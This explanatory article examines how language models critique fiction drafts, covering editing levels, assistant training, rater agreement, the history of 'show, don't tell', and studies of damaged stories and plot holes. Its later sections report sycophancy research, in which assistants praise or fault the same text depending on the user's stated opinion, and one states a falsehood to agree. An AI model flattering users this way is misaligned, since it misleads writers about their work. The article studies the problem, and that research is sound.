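# Generic, flattering and homogenizing tendencies in language-model feedback on writing

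## How a language model comes to give feedback on a manuscript

Many writers now get their first comments on a draft from a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A writer pastes in a story, asks what is wrong with it, and gets a page of comments within seconds. This is *editorial feedback*, meaning comments that praise, criticize or suggest changes but leave the rewriting to the author. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and found that roughly two-thirds of the messages about writing asked for work on text the user had supplied. That category includes editing and translation as well as critique, so it does not show how many messages asked for an opinion, but ChatGPT alone had some 700 million users by July 2025.

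Writers who use language models for feedback on manuscripts tend to complain that the comments are vague or would fit any story, that they praise too much, and that they push the prose toward the conventional. These are separate faults, though people often treat them as one. Understanding why they are separate requires knowing something about what an editor does and how developers train a model to imitate one.

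### The levels of editing

In an invented story, two sisters, Ruth and Joan, spend a week clearing out their late father's butcher's shop. Joan has secretly sold the building, and the story ends when Ruth finds out. Ruth dislikes talk about feelings and answers personal questions by quoting the price of meat.

*Definitions of editorial skills*, a list from Editors Canada, the Canadian association of professional editors, describes levels of editing that run from large to small. Structural editing deals with organization and content, which in fiction means plot, characterization and theme. A structural editor would notice that the reader learns of the sale long before Ruth does, because the buyer's letter lies on the shop counter in the second scene. Stylistic editing, or line editing, deals with meaning, flow and language in paragraphs and sentences. In narrative it also extends to scenes,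 where, under Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024), the editor checks that a passage has its intended effect, that its mood suits its content and that it does not bore. A stylistic editor would object if the sisters' quarrel in the cold room unfolded in long, leisurely sentences. Copy editing covers correctness and consistency, and a copy editor would catch a father who dies in March on page one and in May on page nine. Proofreading checks the pages after layout.

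Manuscript evaluation, which editors also call critiquing, is the editorial job closest to what the writer wants from the chatbot. The editor writes a detailed memo on the strengths and weaknesses of the whole manuscript and how to revise it.

The order of the levels of editing matters. *Manuscript Preparation, Copyediting, and Proofreading*, a question-and-answer page from The Chicago Manual of Style, recommends a thorough line edit as a separate step before the copyedit. Structural decisions should likewise come before the line edit, because there is little point polishing the second scene of the butcher's story if the writer is about to cut it.

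### What good feedback requires

*Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) judges story feedback by four criteria: whether it is valid and fits the story, whether following it would make the story better, whether it finds the biggest problem, and whether it gives praise when, and only when, it is deserved. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) keeps three of these and names them. *Specificity* is the degree to which feedback suits this text and would not fit another. *Priority* is whether it addresses the text's most serious problem. *Actionability* is whether it gives suggestions that the author can carry out and that would improve the text.

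A comment on the butcher's story could meet all three: "The letter in scene two gives the sale away, so the ending has nothing left to reveal. Let Ruth find it after the quarrel." But this is good advice only if the writer wants a surprise. If she wants dread, with the reader waiting for Ruth to find out what everyone else knows, the letter is in the right place and the story's biggest problem is elsewhere. A critic has to work out what the writer is attempting before ranking the story's problems. This is the reason for the weight Editors Canada puts on the author's goals and intentions, and for the rule that an editor improving a passage should change only what it needs.

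Human critics often give vague or misdirected feedback too. *Responding to Student Writing* (Sommers, 1982) studied the comments of thirty-five writing teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma. Most of the comments would have fit another student's essay equally well. The teachers gave a misplaced comma the same weight as a failure of logic, and they drew students away from their own purposes toward the teacher's. One student had argued both that nuclear power was an unpleasant necessity and that it was quite safe. The teacher ignored the contradiction and gave general rules for composing an essay. Students sometimes followed every comment and handed in a worse draft. The study covered student essays, not fiction, but it weakens the case for treating human feedback as the standard that models fall short of. It is still an open question what a model's training adds to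 these faults.

### How developers make an assistant model

Developers build a model of this kind in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text. The result is a program that continues documents. In an example from Lambert's textbook on the later stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large pretrained model received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of website text. Given a short story and the question "What is wrong with this?", such a model might produce a critique or more story. Pretraining text presumably includes many writing guides, reviews and workshop discussions, and what a model can say about fiction must come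 largely from there.

The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers, some written by people and others by existing models. The model learns to respond to a request instead of continuing its text. If the examples include critiques, it also learns the form of a critique, with a friendly opening, a list of strengths and a list of things to work on.

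Then comes *preference training*, which uses judgments of which of two answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the recipe that later work built on. Its developers began with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on answers that hired labelers had written. They next collected comparisons between two outputs for the same request, and on these they trained a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single score. Finally they let the fine-tuned model produce answers, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted it so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. (The formulas can wait until the question of flattery needs them.)

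Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy example answers, whereas preference training steers it toward the whole answers people like better. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Commercial developers combine scores from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the company's considerations whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

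A more recent method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, checks a model's output against something known, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. It has raised performance in fields where such checks exist. A critique of a short story has no single right answer to check against, so training a model to write better critiques depends on someone's judgment of critiques, or on a model that has learned to predict that judgment.

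### What a rater can check

Suppose a rater must choose the better of two critiques of the butcher's story. In a minute the rater can see which is more courteous and fluent, and which looks more thorough because it has separate headings for plot, character and style. The rater would have to read the whole story attentively to judge whether the buyer's letter is its main problem. Finding out whether moving the letter would help requires revising the story and reading the new version. Raters in a hurry may also favour familiar, predictable text over unfamiliar text of equal quality, a tendency called *typicality bias*.

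The ratings that Rashkin and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Three people judged each of 1,920 pieces of model feedback on very short stories, after writing their own feedback so that they would read carefully. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Question for the raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
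| Does the feedback praise, suggest changes, or do both? | 0.95 |
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.61 |
| Would following the suggestion improve the story? | 0.40 |
| Would it fix the biggest issue? | 0.33 |
| If the feedback calls the story perfect, is that right? | 0.15 |

Raters agree less on whether feedback is true than on its surface features. The figures do not measure the time raters spent, and low agreement can reflect differences of taste as well as careless reading. Either way, shallow questions give the clearest training signal. Stahl and colleagues trained three scoring models on the same ratings, and the scores correlated with the human ones at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority. Disagreement among the raters probably explains part of that gap, since no scoring model can reliably predict a verdict on which people differ. There is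 a similar pattern in reward models that score stories rather than critiques of stories. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models matched readers' preferences poorly overall, did better on fluency than on other qualities, and tended to favour the more fluent story.

All of this is about stories that average 62 words. In a novel, far more things could be the biggest problem, and many of them show only across hundreds of pages, so there is little reason to expect raters to agree more about novels.

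### Why critiques matter to people other than the writer

Model critiques have a second audience because judging creative work is slow. Teachers told Sommers that they spent 20 to 40 minutes commenting on each student paper. For a class of 20 students who each write eight papers, that is between 53 and 107 hours a semester. Reading a 90,000-word novel once takes six hours at 250 words a minute, and reaching a considered verdict, with notes and a second look at the doubtful chapters, takes days. Rashkin and colleagues kept to short stories partly because longer ones would demand far more of the people rating them.

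Acquisitions editors, prize juries and teachers all have more pages than they can read well. So do the raters who give AI developers preference judgments about long creative texts. A critique that arrives in seconds is attractive to all of them. In *critique-assisted evaluation*, a human judges a work with a model-written critique at hand. Some evaluations leave out the human and use a *model judge*, a language model that scores texts or chooses between them.

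A critique can mislead a juror who has only skimmed the butcher's story. If it admires the setting and lists four clumsy sentences, the juror can quickly confirm that the sentences are clumsy but has no prompt to wonder about the letter on the counter. The juror then wrongly concludes that the story is sound and needs only polishing. The experiments on assisted evaluators, discussed later, address how often this happens. If the juror is a developer's rater, the mistaken verdict may also become training data for the next model.

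### Generic, flattering, homogenizing

Three invented comments on the butcher's story show how the alleged tendencies come apart.

"The pacing drags in the middle, and the secondary characters need more depth" is *stock advice*, which a critic could give on almost any draft. It is generic, but it contains no praise and does not push the prose in any particular direction, since the writer could deepen a character in many ways. Advice can mention a story's details and still be stock. "Show, don't tell: let us feel Ruth's grief when she opens the ledger" names a character and an object, but a critic could reuse it for another story by changing both.

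Suppose a model gives this comment on a scene that is merely competent: "When Ruth goes on polishing the scales that Joan has already sold, the story reaches the level of Alice Munro. Leave it exactly as it is." The comment is flattering, even though it is specific to this story and changes none of its sentences. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what pleases or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. In editorial feedback, its most important form is *excessive praise*, which is praise that exceeds the merits of the work. Praise itself is not a fault. Participants in the study reported in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) tried a feedback tool named Writor and rated its balance of praise and criticism above every other quality. To guard against sycophancy, Writor's designers made its praise specific and combined it with criticism. Specific praise helps a writer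 see what to keep, but it can still be false, as in the comment about the scales.

"Ruth's habit of answering questions with meat prices is distracting. Have her tell Joan plainly that she feels betrayed." This comment is free of flattery and specific to the story, and the writer could act on it in ten minutes. Following it would also remove the story's most distinctive feature. A good human editor might give the same advice and be right, but it becomes a problem when a model gives thousands of writers advice that pushes their stories in the same direction. *Homogenization* is a rise in similarity among texts, or among critiques, produced by different people, so a single comment can contribute to it but cannot be homogenization by itself. Generic advice can also fit this definition, because if every writer is told that the pacing drags, the critiques have become more alike, whether or not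 the stories do.

Each tendency therefore needs its own kind of evidence. A researcher can test fairly quickly whether a comment is generic by checking whether it also fits a different story. Detecting excessive praise requires independent judgments of the work, which are slow to collect and often disagree. Detecting homogenization requires comparing many drafts by many writers from before and after they took the advice.

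## Generic advice and missed problems

An early test supports the complaint that a model's comments would fit any story. In about early 2024, a group of Australian book editors gave ChatGPT "The Ninch", a 2,500-word short story by one of the group, and described the results in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Four other editors had already worked on the story over three drafts, so the group could compare ChatGPT's comments with human comments on the same drafts. The group used the free version of ChatGPT, which could correct the story only in pieces of 300 to 500 words, so the test is a poor guide to current products.

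### ChatGPT's advice on "The Ninch"

In the story, a mother reflects on her wild, sea-loving daughter, whom she sees as a "southern selkie", a folklore creature that is a seal in the water and human on land. At the end, the mother pinches the webbed skin between her own toes, each toe a small peninsula, which gives the title a further meaning.

The group said that they wanted to submit the story to a literary journal and asked for editorial suggestions. ChatGPT summarized the themes and recommended:

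- more description of the coast and of the characters' appearance
- more dialogue, and more of the characters' inner thoughts
- shorter sentences and paragraphs
- fuller symbolism and earlier foreshadowing
- an ending that resolves the mystery
- "show don't tell"

ChatGPT also suggested that the author reconsider the title and read the story aloud. The editors thought most of this advice was sound but said it could apply to almost any text. Apart from the coast, nothing on the list is specific to this story. ChatGPT did not identify the story's genre, one of the first things an editor assesses, or connect the title with the webbed toes.

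Claire Corbett, the fiction editor of the literary journal Overland, had read the same draft and rejected it with comments. She called the final transition the biggest problem, because the narrator's emotions did not seem to fit the situation. She also found the story's quotations about drowning heavy-handed, because they created unease that should have come from the narrator. ChatGPT's advice on foreshadowing was related to this weakness but did not identify it, and an author who followed it might have moved a drowning quotation forward or added another. Corbett also used a general rule, that choices drive stories, but she applied it to this story by asking what decision the narrator faces.

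The group then gave ChatGPT the two later drafts with the same request. The author had revised the story in response to Corbett and a second editor, Nicola Redhouse, and by the third draft the editors at the journal Meanjin wanted only minimal changes. ChatGPT returned much the same list each time even though the story had improved, so its advice was probably not a response to the draft.

When the group asked ChatGPT to apply its advice, it produced a much shorter story with phrases such as "a sense of unease washed over me". The selkie became a girl who comes home holding up "a shiny fish". ChatGPT did better at correcting tense, spelling and punctuation, although it restored prepositions that the author had left out for style.

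The comparison used one story, one product and a set of brief prompts. The judges knew which comments came from ChatGPT, and one judge had written the story. The human comments were ones that had already helped her. A blind comparison across many stories would be much stronger evidence.

### Where "show, don't tell" comes from

The advice to show rather than tell is the best-known item on ChatGPT's list and the hardest to define. The University of Hamburg's *Telling vs. Showing*, a reference entry on narrative theory, explains that showing gives readers the impression of witnessing events, while telling gives them the impression of hearing a report. The entry adds that there is little agreement among scholars on the exact distinction. *Key Theories of Wayne C. Booth* (2017) gives "ten years went by" as a clear example of telling. To show the ten years, a writer would have to describe the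 changes those years brought.

According to the playwright Arthur Krows, the American dramatist Mark Swan was using an early version of the motto, "Show – not tell", in the 1910s. The advice suits the stage, where there is usually no narrator. The English critic Percy Lubbock made a similar case for novels in *The Craft of Fiction* (1921), writing that the art of fiction begins only when "the novelist thinks of his story as a matter to be shown".

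*Key Theories of Wayne C. Booth* presents Lubbock as thinking that telling is crude, but Lubbock's own book is more permissive. Soon after the line about showing, he concedes that the novelist "must state, must tell, must narrate", because a novel is a series of statements. He distinguishes scenic presentation, which shows the reader a particular hour, from panoramic presentation, which surveys a stretch of life, and he expects a novel to alternate between them. His example is *Madame Bovary*, in which Flaubert opens with the boy Charles Bovary arriving at school, then summarizes his parents, his home and his later studies. Lubbock thinks the only law that binds a novelist throughout is to follow some consistent plan.

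Teachers passed on a shorter version, "show, don't tell", which writing students at Chapel Hill heard endlessly in about the 1950s, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wayne Booth 1921-2005*. Booth's *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961) contains the best-known criticism of the rule. Its first chapter opens by quoting the critic Joseph Warren Beach, who sorted novelists into those who tell and those who, like Henry James, show. Booth replied that every choice in a text reflects an author's judgment, including which scene to show, so an author can adopt disguises but "can never choose to disappear". If he is right, a scene is a less obvious way of telling, and the writer has to decide which way suits the work. He thought a useful rule could become a harmful dogma, and one of the book's headings is "From Justified Revolt to Crippling Dogma".

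The rule stayed in use after his death. The Kenyon Review's *In Defense of "Show Don't Tell"* (2018) counts it among the hallmark mantras of creative writing programs and notes that Mark McGurl used it in a part title of *The Program Era* (2009), his history of those programs. Some novelists now object to it on cultural grounds. Viet Thanh Nguyen, in *Viet Thanh Nguyen Reveals How Writers' Workshops Can Be Hostile* (2017), argues that workshops present the rule as universal when it expresses the taste of a particular group, mostly white and middle-class. He wants writers from outside that group to be free "not just to show, but to tell". Ingrid Rojas Contreras, in an interview with Electric Literature, says that telling is an art too, and that such maxims push writers toward an Anglo-American style. Neither novelist measured this effect. Teachers have repeated the maxim for some seventy years,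 so it must be common in the text from which models learn, and it is unsurprising that models repeat it.

### When telling is the right choice

Suppose the butcher's story contains this sentence, just before the quarrel in the cold room:

> For eleven years after their mother died, Joan drove over every Sunday with a casserole, and every Sunday Ruth told her what the beef ought to have cost.

This is telling, and a critic who applied the rule would ask to see one of those Sundays. The writer might produce the following:

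> Joan set the dish on the table and wiped the steam from her glasses. Ruth lifted the lid. "What did he charge you for that?" she said. Joan told her. "You were robbed," said Ruth, and fetched the plates.

The scene is fine in itself, but it works less well here than the original sentence, which is about repetition. The sentence covers more than five hundred Sundays, and its comedy and sadness both depend on that number. Because the scene covers only one, the writer would have to add that this happened every week, which is telling again. Dialogue and gesture also suggest that an occasion matters, so readers will expect this Sunday to have consequences when it has none. The scene also delays the quarrel, which does have consequences.

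"Show, don't tell" would be good advice about a different sentence: "Ruth was a guarded woman who hid her feelings behind talk of money." Readers can already work that out from Ruth's remarks about prices, and the explanation spoils it. Both sentences tell, and the rule gives no way to decide which one to cut. The critic has to know what each sentence is there to do. ChatGPT included the rule in a list without saying which sentences it applied to, which left the author to work that out.

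The rule also appears in software that grades models. *RAVEL* (2026), a framework for testing how models compose and edit text, includes a prompt that has a model judge act as a senior literary editor. Its first criterion rewards replacing "telling" with "showing". A model that turned the casserole sentence into a scene would satisfy that criterion, but the prompt also covers imagery and pace, and a careful judge might mark the scene down on those.

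### Damaged stories and the comments they received

The test of "The Ninch" relied on a few people's impressions of one story. Rashkin and colleagues collected far more data by deliberately damaging stories and testing whether models detected the damage.

The researchers took 326 very short stories from public collections, including everyday anecdotes, fables and illustrations of proverbs, and made three damaged copies of each. They made the first by machine-translating the story into German and back into English ten times, the second by swapping two neighbouring sentences, and the third by deleting a sentence at random. In one original, a family on vacation in Italy asks a stranger to take a group photograph, the stranger obliges, and the picture becomes the family's favourite. The ten rounds of translation changed "They obliged" to "You hesitated". In the swapped copy, the photograph is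 already the favourite before the stranger agrees to take it.

Including the originals, there were 1,304 stories. Eight models commented on all of them: two sizes of Bloomz, two of Gemma, two of Gemini 1.5, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used four prompts. One asked for a bulleted list of feedback and named the kinds of fault to look for, and another asked for the list without naming any. A third asked for one sentence on the most important problem. The fourth, "spot the problem", told the model that the text contained one problem and asked the model to find it. Each prompt told the model that, if there were no problems, it should reply that the text was perfect. The researchers ran every prompt with and without two worked examples, which brought the total to 83,456 pieces of feedback.

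Human raters then judged 1,920 of these, 240 from each model. The table gives average scores between 0 and 1. The last column covers only the damaged stories and records whether the feedback would have repaired the damage.

| Model | Specific to the story | Suggestions correct | Finds the biggest problem | Repairs the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Bloomz 176B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
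| Gemma 9B | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Apart from the two Bloomz models, which often failed to produce usable feedback, the models usually gave feedback specific to the story but often missed its biggest problem. They scored between 0.86 and 0.95 on specificity and between 0.61 and 0.76 on finding the biggest problem.

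The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Raters could answer that they saw no big problem in a story, and the researchers counted that answer as zero, the same as a missed problem. This lowers the scores for finding the biggest problem, especially on undamaged stories. But a list of seven comments got full credit if any one of them identified the biggest problem. This raises the scores, even though a writer given the list would still have to work out which comment matters.

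Feedback scores varied with the kind of damage. The average across all the models was 0.58 for repairing the garbled translations, but only 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. Garbled wording is visible in the sentence where it occurs, whereas detecting a missing or misplaced event requires tracking what happens from one sentence to the next. In a longer work, this is part of structural editing.

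#### "The text is perfect as-is"

Models called 23 percent of the undamaged stories perfect, but also 21 percent of the stories with a missing sentence, so the verdict was unreliable. They made this mistake somewhat less often with swapped sentences (15 percent) and garbled translations (13 percent).

Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that called stories perfect at random would be right about 25 percent of the time. Both Bloomz models were at that level. When GPT-3.5 called a story perfect, it was right 29 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4 and 52 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Gemini 1.5 Pro called a story perfect in only 7 percent of its replies. The wording of the prompt could affect the verdict more than the story did. When the "spot the problem" prompt stated that the text contained a problem and included no worked examples, GPT-3.5 replied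 that the text was perfect in 85 percent of cases.

Raters often disagreed with these verdicts too, accepting 57 percent of GPT-4's and 43 percent of GPT-3.5's. These figures are rough because raters disagreed with one another more on this question than on any other. The Gemini and Gemma models gave the verdict too rarely for their percentages to be reliable.

#### Suggestions that stories did not need

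The models also often criticized undamaged stories. They called the text perfect in fewer than a quarter of their replies to these stories, and raters scored their suggestions 0.63 for correctness, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for the damaged versions. Rashkin and colleagues rightly do not treat criticism of an undamaged story as an error in itself, because the story can still be weak. But the lower score suggests that models tend to offer changes even when they find little to correct. By contrast, Meanjin's editors left the third draft of "The Ninch" almost alone.

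Rashkin and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the comments written by the models and by the human raters. The raters more often reported no problem, and they commented more on spelling, grammar and whether events made sense in sequence. Models commented more on style and on information to add or remove. They also objected that some stories were unrealistic because the animals talked, though talking animals are normal in fables. The sorting was imperfect, since Gemini's labels matched a researcher's for 84 percent of a sample of 480 comments. Still, the models' tendency to suggest additions resembles ChatGPT's requests for more description, dialogue and inner thoughts in "The Ninch".

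#### Asking for the problem directly

Asking for only the one thing that is wrong, as a writer tired of long lists might, was the worst approach in this study. Feedback from the "spot the problem" prompt scored 0.44 for finding the biggest problem, compared with 0.54 for the prompt that asked for one sentence and 0.72 for the bulleted list that named kinds of fault. It also scored lowest for correctness.

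A list has more chances to include the right answer, which explains some of the difference but not why "spot the problem" did worse than the other one-sentence prompt. Rashkin and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it. One possible reason is that models are told there is a problem even when the story is undamaged, which may lead them to invent one. The two worked examples did not help either. Models tended to copy the comments in the examples, and specificity fell from 0.85 to 0.80.

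### Specific comments that are still bad advice

One of the damaged stories is a fable about a bat. A lynx catches the bat and refuses to spare him because she is the enemy of all birds. Later another lynx catches him and says that she is the enemy of all mice. The bat assures her that he is a bird and escapes a second time. But the story has no first escape, because the sentence in which the bat talks his way out by claiming to be a mouse is missing. The model's feedback was that the text contradicts itself about what the lynx preys on.

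A rater would have to call that comment specific, because it could not apply to many other stories. But it is wrong, because there are two lynxes and the contrast between them is the point of the fable. Making them agree would ruin the joke without filling the gap.

Specific comments can also be stock advice. In another of the stories, a woman hesitates at a door, opens it and is frightened when her brother leaps out. A model's feedback was to describe exactly how he leaped, vary the sentences more, and add more detail about the characters and more emotion. Raters were instructed to count feedback as specific if it mentioned characters or events or quoted the text, whether or not it was accurate or helpful, so the comment about the brother would qualify. But with the details changed, all of this advice would suit the butcher's story just as well.

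This helps explain why the raters gave high scores for specificity while the Australian editors found ChatGPT's advice generic. The editors were judging whether the story had prompted a comment, while the raters were judging whether the comment referred to the story. A comment on a story of only a few dozen words can easily meet the raters' standard by mentioning one detail.

A developer can require a model to refer to specific parts of a text. The prompt in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) asks a model to review fiction as an editor would. It requires the model to base every judgment on scenes or passages and asks what the author should change first. But it also limits each review to one aspect of craft. A review of dialogue alone may rank the faults in the dialogue correctly, but the author can't learn from it that the dialogue matters less than the ending.

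The study has serious limits. The stories were very short, the flaws were artificial, and the models date from 2022 to 2024. A deleted sentence is also a simpler fault than those in most real drafts because it has a correct repair. But Stahl and colleagues point out that the most critical issue in a creative work can vary with the author's intent.

### Plot holes and longer fiction

For longer stories, the clearest evidence concerns plot holes, which are easier to score than most structural faults because a story either contradicts itself or does not. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether models could find them, focusing on continuity errors. A continuity error is a statement that must be false given the rest of the story and what readers take for granted.

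To plant an error, the researchers had a model pick a fact from the first act of a published story and rewrite the story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. If the butcher's story first established that Ruth had never learned to drive, the later acts would come from a version in which she drives. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept a story only if a majority agreed that the error was real.

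The main test had 207 stories with planted errors and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words. A harder set of 200 fairy tales ran from 1,200 to 4,000 words and averaged about 2,700. Models had to decide whether a story contained an error and, if so, quote the faulty lines and the lines they contradicted. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no verdicts and a stricter score that also requires the quoted lines to be right. A model that always answered "no error" would score about 50% on both.

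| Reader | Short: verdict | Short: verdict and lines | Longer: verdict | Longer: verdict and lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| English undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | not reported | not reported |

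On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the nine undergraduates, who had read a sample of 50. On the longer stories, its yes-or-no verdicts were only slightly better than those of a program that never reports an error, and it did much worse than that program on the stricter score. OpenAI's o1, the best model on the longer stories, barely beat the program on the stricter score. The longer stories have no human score, so people may have found them harder too.

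More computation before answering did not reliably help. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.52 on the short stories at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 0.47 at its highest, where it generated about five times as much text as the story. Ahuja and colleagues observed that the models' reasoning often kept building on a mistaken suspicion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, improving from 0.55 to 0.66 with extended reasoning.

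The undergraduates' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, while the models also reported problems that did not exist. They took a character's bluff for an inconsistency, lost count of who was still alive, misjudged how much time had passed and treated magic in fairy tales as a breach of logic. The mistake about magic resembles the complaint about talking animals, and ChatGPT's failure to mention the genre of "The Ninch" may have a similar cause. A reader who does not know a story's genre cannot tell its conventions from its faults. Writers who receive such reports have to look for problems that are not there, and may introduce real ones when they revise.

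These models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. Newer models may do much better on stories of this length, but a novel would still be a much larger task. Ahuja and colleagues note that the number of possible contradictions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of sentences. A 90,000-word novel is about 33 times as long as the average story in their harder set, so it has about 1,100 times as many pairs of sentences to compare.

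More recent work has begun to break the task into steps. The checker in *Lost in Stories* (2026) first has a model extract passages where contradictions are likely, such as those about timeline or characterization. It then compares the passages in pairs and records quotations and an explanation for each contradiction it reports. The tool grades machine-written stories, but its output resembles what a copy editor might send an author.

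Length remains a problem even for a model that only has to list contradictions. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), a model judge read whole machine-written stories. The number of errors it reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40 percent as the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, then by about 40 percent again from 50,000 to 100,000. A story five times as long therefore yielded fewer than twice as many reported errors. The paper attributes the drop to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in so long a text, not to better writing. Its remedy is to have the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words while checking that passage against everything earlier. A novelist could try something similar by submitting the whole manuscript and asking about one chapter at a time, though the paper did not test this as a way of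 giving feedback to authors.

Better contradiction checking would also miss many of the problems a structural editor looks for. The buyer's letter in the butcher's story contradicts nothing, so even a perfect checker would not flag it.

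## Praise that exceeds the merits of the work

A model that misses the buyer's letter in the butcher's story may still praise the story highly, which gives the writer a reason to stop looking for the fault. The praise is clearly excessive when a model calls a story perfect after a researcher has deleted a sentence from it. For most drafts, though, nobody has established how much praise the work deserves, so research on flattering feedback has had to find ways around this problem.

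### Praise, warmth and encouragement

A friendly tone is poor evidence of excessive praise. "I can tell how much these sisters mean to you, and I hope you keep going" is warm but contains no evaluation. "The quarrel in the cold room is as good as anything published this year" is very high praise, even in a flat tone. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performances or products, which excludes sympathy and encouragement.

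They also tested whether existing measures of ingratiating behaviour could identify the replies that human annotators had labelled excessive. They report AUROC, the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen excessive reply above a randomly chosen appropriate one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A measure of emotional validation scored 0.48, while a measure of indirectness, meaning the avoidance of disagreement and criticism, scored 0.73. For a writer reading a critique, a lack of criticism is therefore a better sign of excessive praise than emotional validation is.

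Praise also differs in its target. "You are a born storyteller" praises the person, "You have clearly revised this with care" praises the effort or process, and "The ending is superb" praises the result. Psychologists separate these because they seem to have different effects. In the research that Vennemeyer and colleagues summarize, praise of the person is associated with self-esteem that depends on success, and praise of the process with greater persistence. The models they tested mostly praised results. This kind of praise matters most in editorial feedback, since a writer who believes the ending is superb will leave it alone.

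### The same poem, liked and disliked

Comparing two comments on the same text removes the need to know how good the text is. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) applies this method to five assistants that are now long out of date: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The researchers used 300 short arguments, a set of solutions to mathematics problems, and 400 short free-verse poems that models had written in the style of, for example, "a hobbyist teen poet" or "a revered wise poet". They first asked the assistants to comment on each text without indicating the user's opinion of it. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original and chose the more positive.

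The assistants' comments were often more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. If the added sentence had no effect, the new comment would be the more positive of the two about half the time. In one example, Claude 2 called a paragraph on why the Sun looks white from space a strong scientific argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user claimed to dislike it, Claude 2 falsely objected that sunlight does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths.

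Suppose a poem deserves an amount of praise *q*, and the assistant gives it praise *a* when the user likes it and *b* when the user dislikes it. The excess praise is *a* − *q* in the first case and *b* − *q* in the second. The difference between them is *a* − *b*, whatever the value of *q*, so the poem's quality cannot explain it.

But the same subtraction misses some kinds of flattery. An assistant that called every poem a masterpiece, whoever wrote it, would pass the test, because *a* and *b* would be equal. The score also measures how often the comments became more positive, not by how much. And because GPT-4 judged only which comment was more positive, a tactful rewording counted as much as a changed verdict. A human tutor might well choose gentler words when talking to a poem's author than to someone else, without thinking any better of the poem. The liking and disliking conditions are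 therefore more informative, since a reader's opinion of a poem gives a critic little reason to change the assessment.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) repeated the test with an open model, Starling-LM, and 100 poems. The model's comments were more positive than the neutral ones for 70 percent of the poems the user liked, but for only 7 percent of those the user disliked. Relative to the 50 percent expected by chance, dislike had about twice the effect of liking, perhaps because the neutral comments were already favourable and left little room for more praise. A novelist who claimed to dislike her manuscript would probably get more criticism from such a model, though some of it might be as false as Claude 2's remark about sunlight.

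Feedback with less praise is not always more accurate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a positivity figure for critiques of poems and treats a lower figure as better. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one instruction to avoid sycophancy lowered the figure from 46 to 29 percent, while a differently worded one had no effect. The percentages for poems are all multiples of 1/28, so the sample was probably 28 poems and the drop amounted to five of them. Even a large drop would be an improvement only if the earlier praise was undeserved, which a measure of positivity cannot show.

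### Estimating what a contribution deserves

Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to estimate directly how much praise was deserved. Each of their test cases paired a user, anyone from a five-year-old to a professor, with something the user had said. In some cases the user answered a question with a known answer, taken from school arithmetic problems or multiple-choice tests in chemistry and economics. In others the user offered moral reasoning or a statement that the user claimed was profound. These statements, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from generators of impressive-sounding nonsense.

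To score the model's reply, a second model first rates the intensity of each sentence of praise from 0 to 1, with "That's correct" near the bottom. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise.

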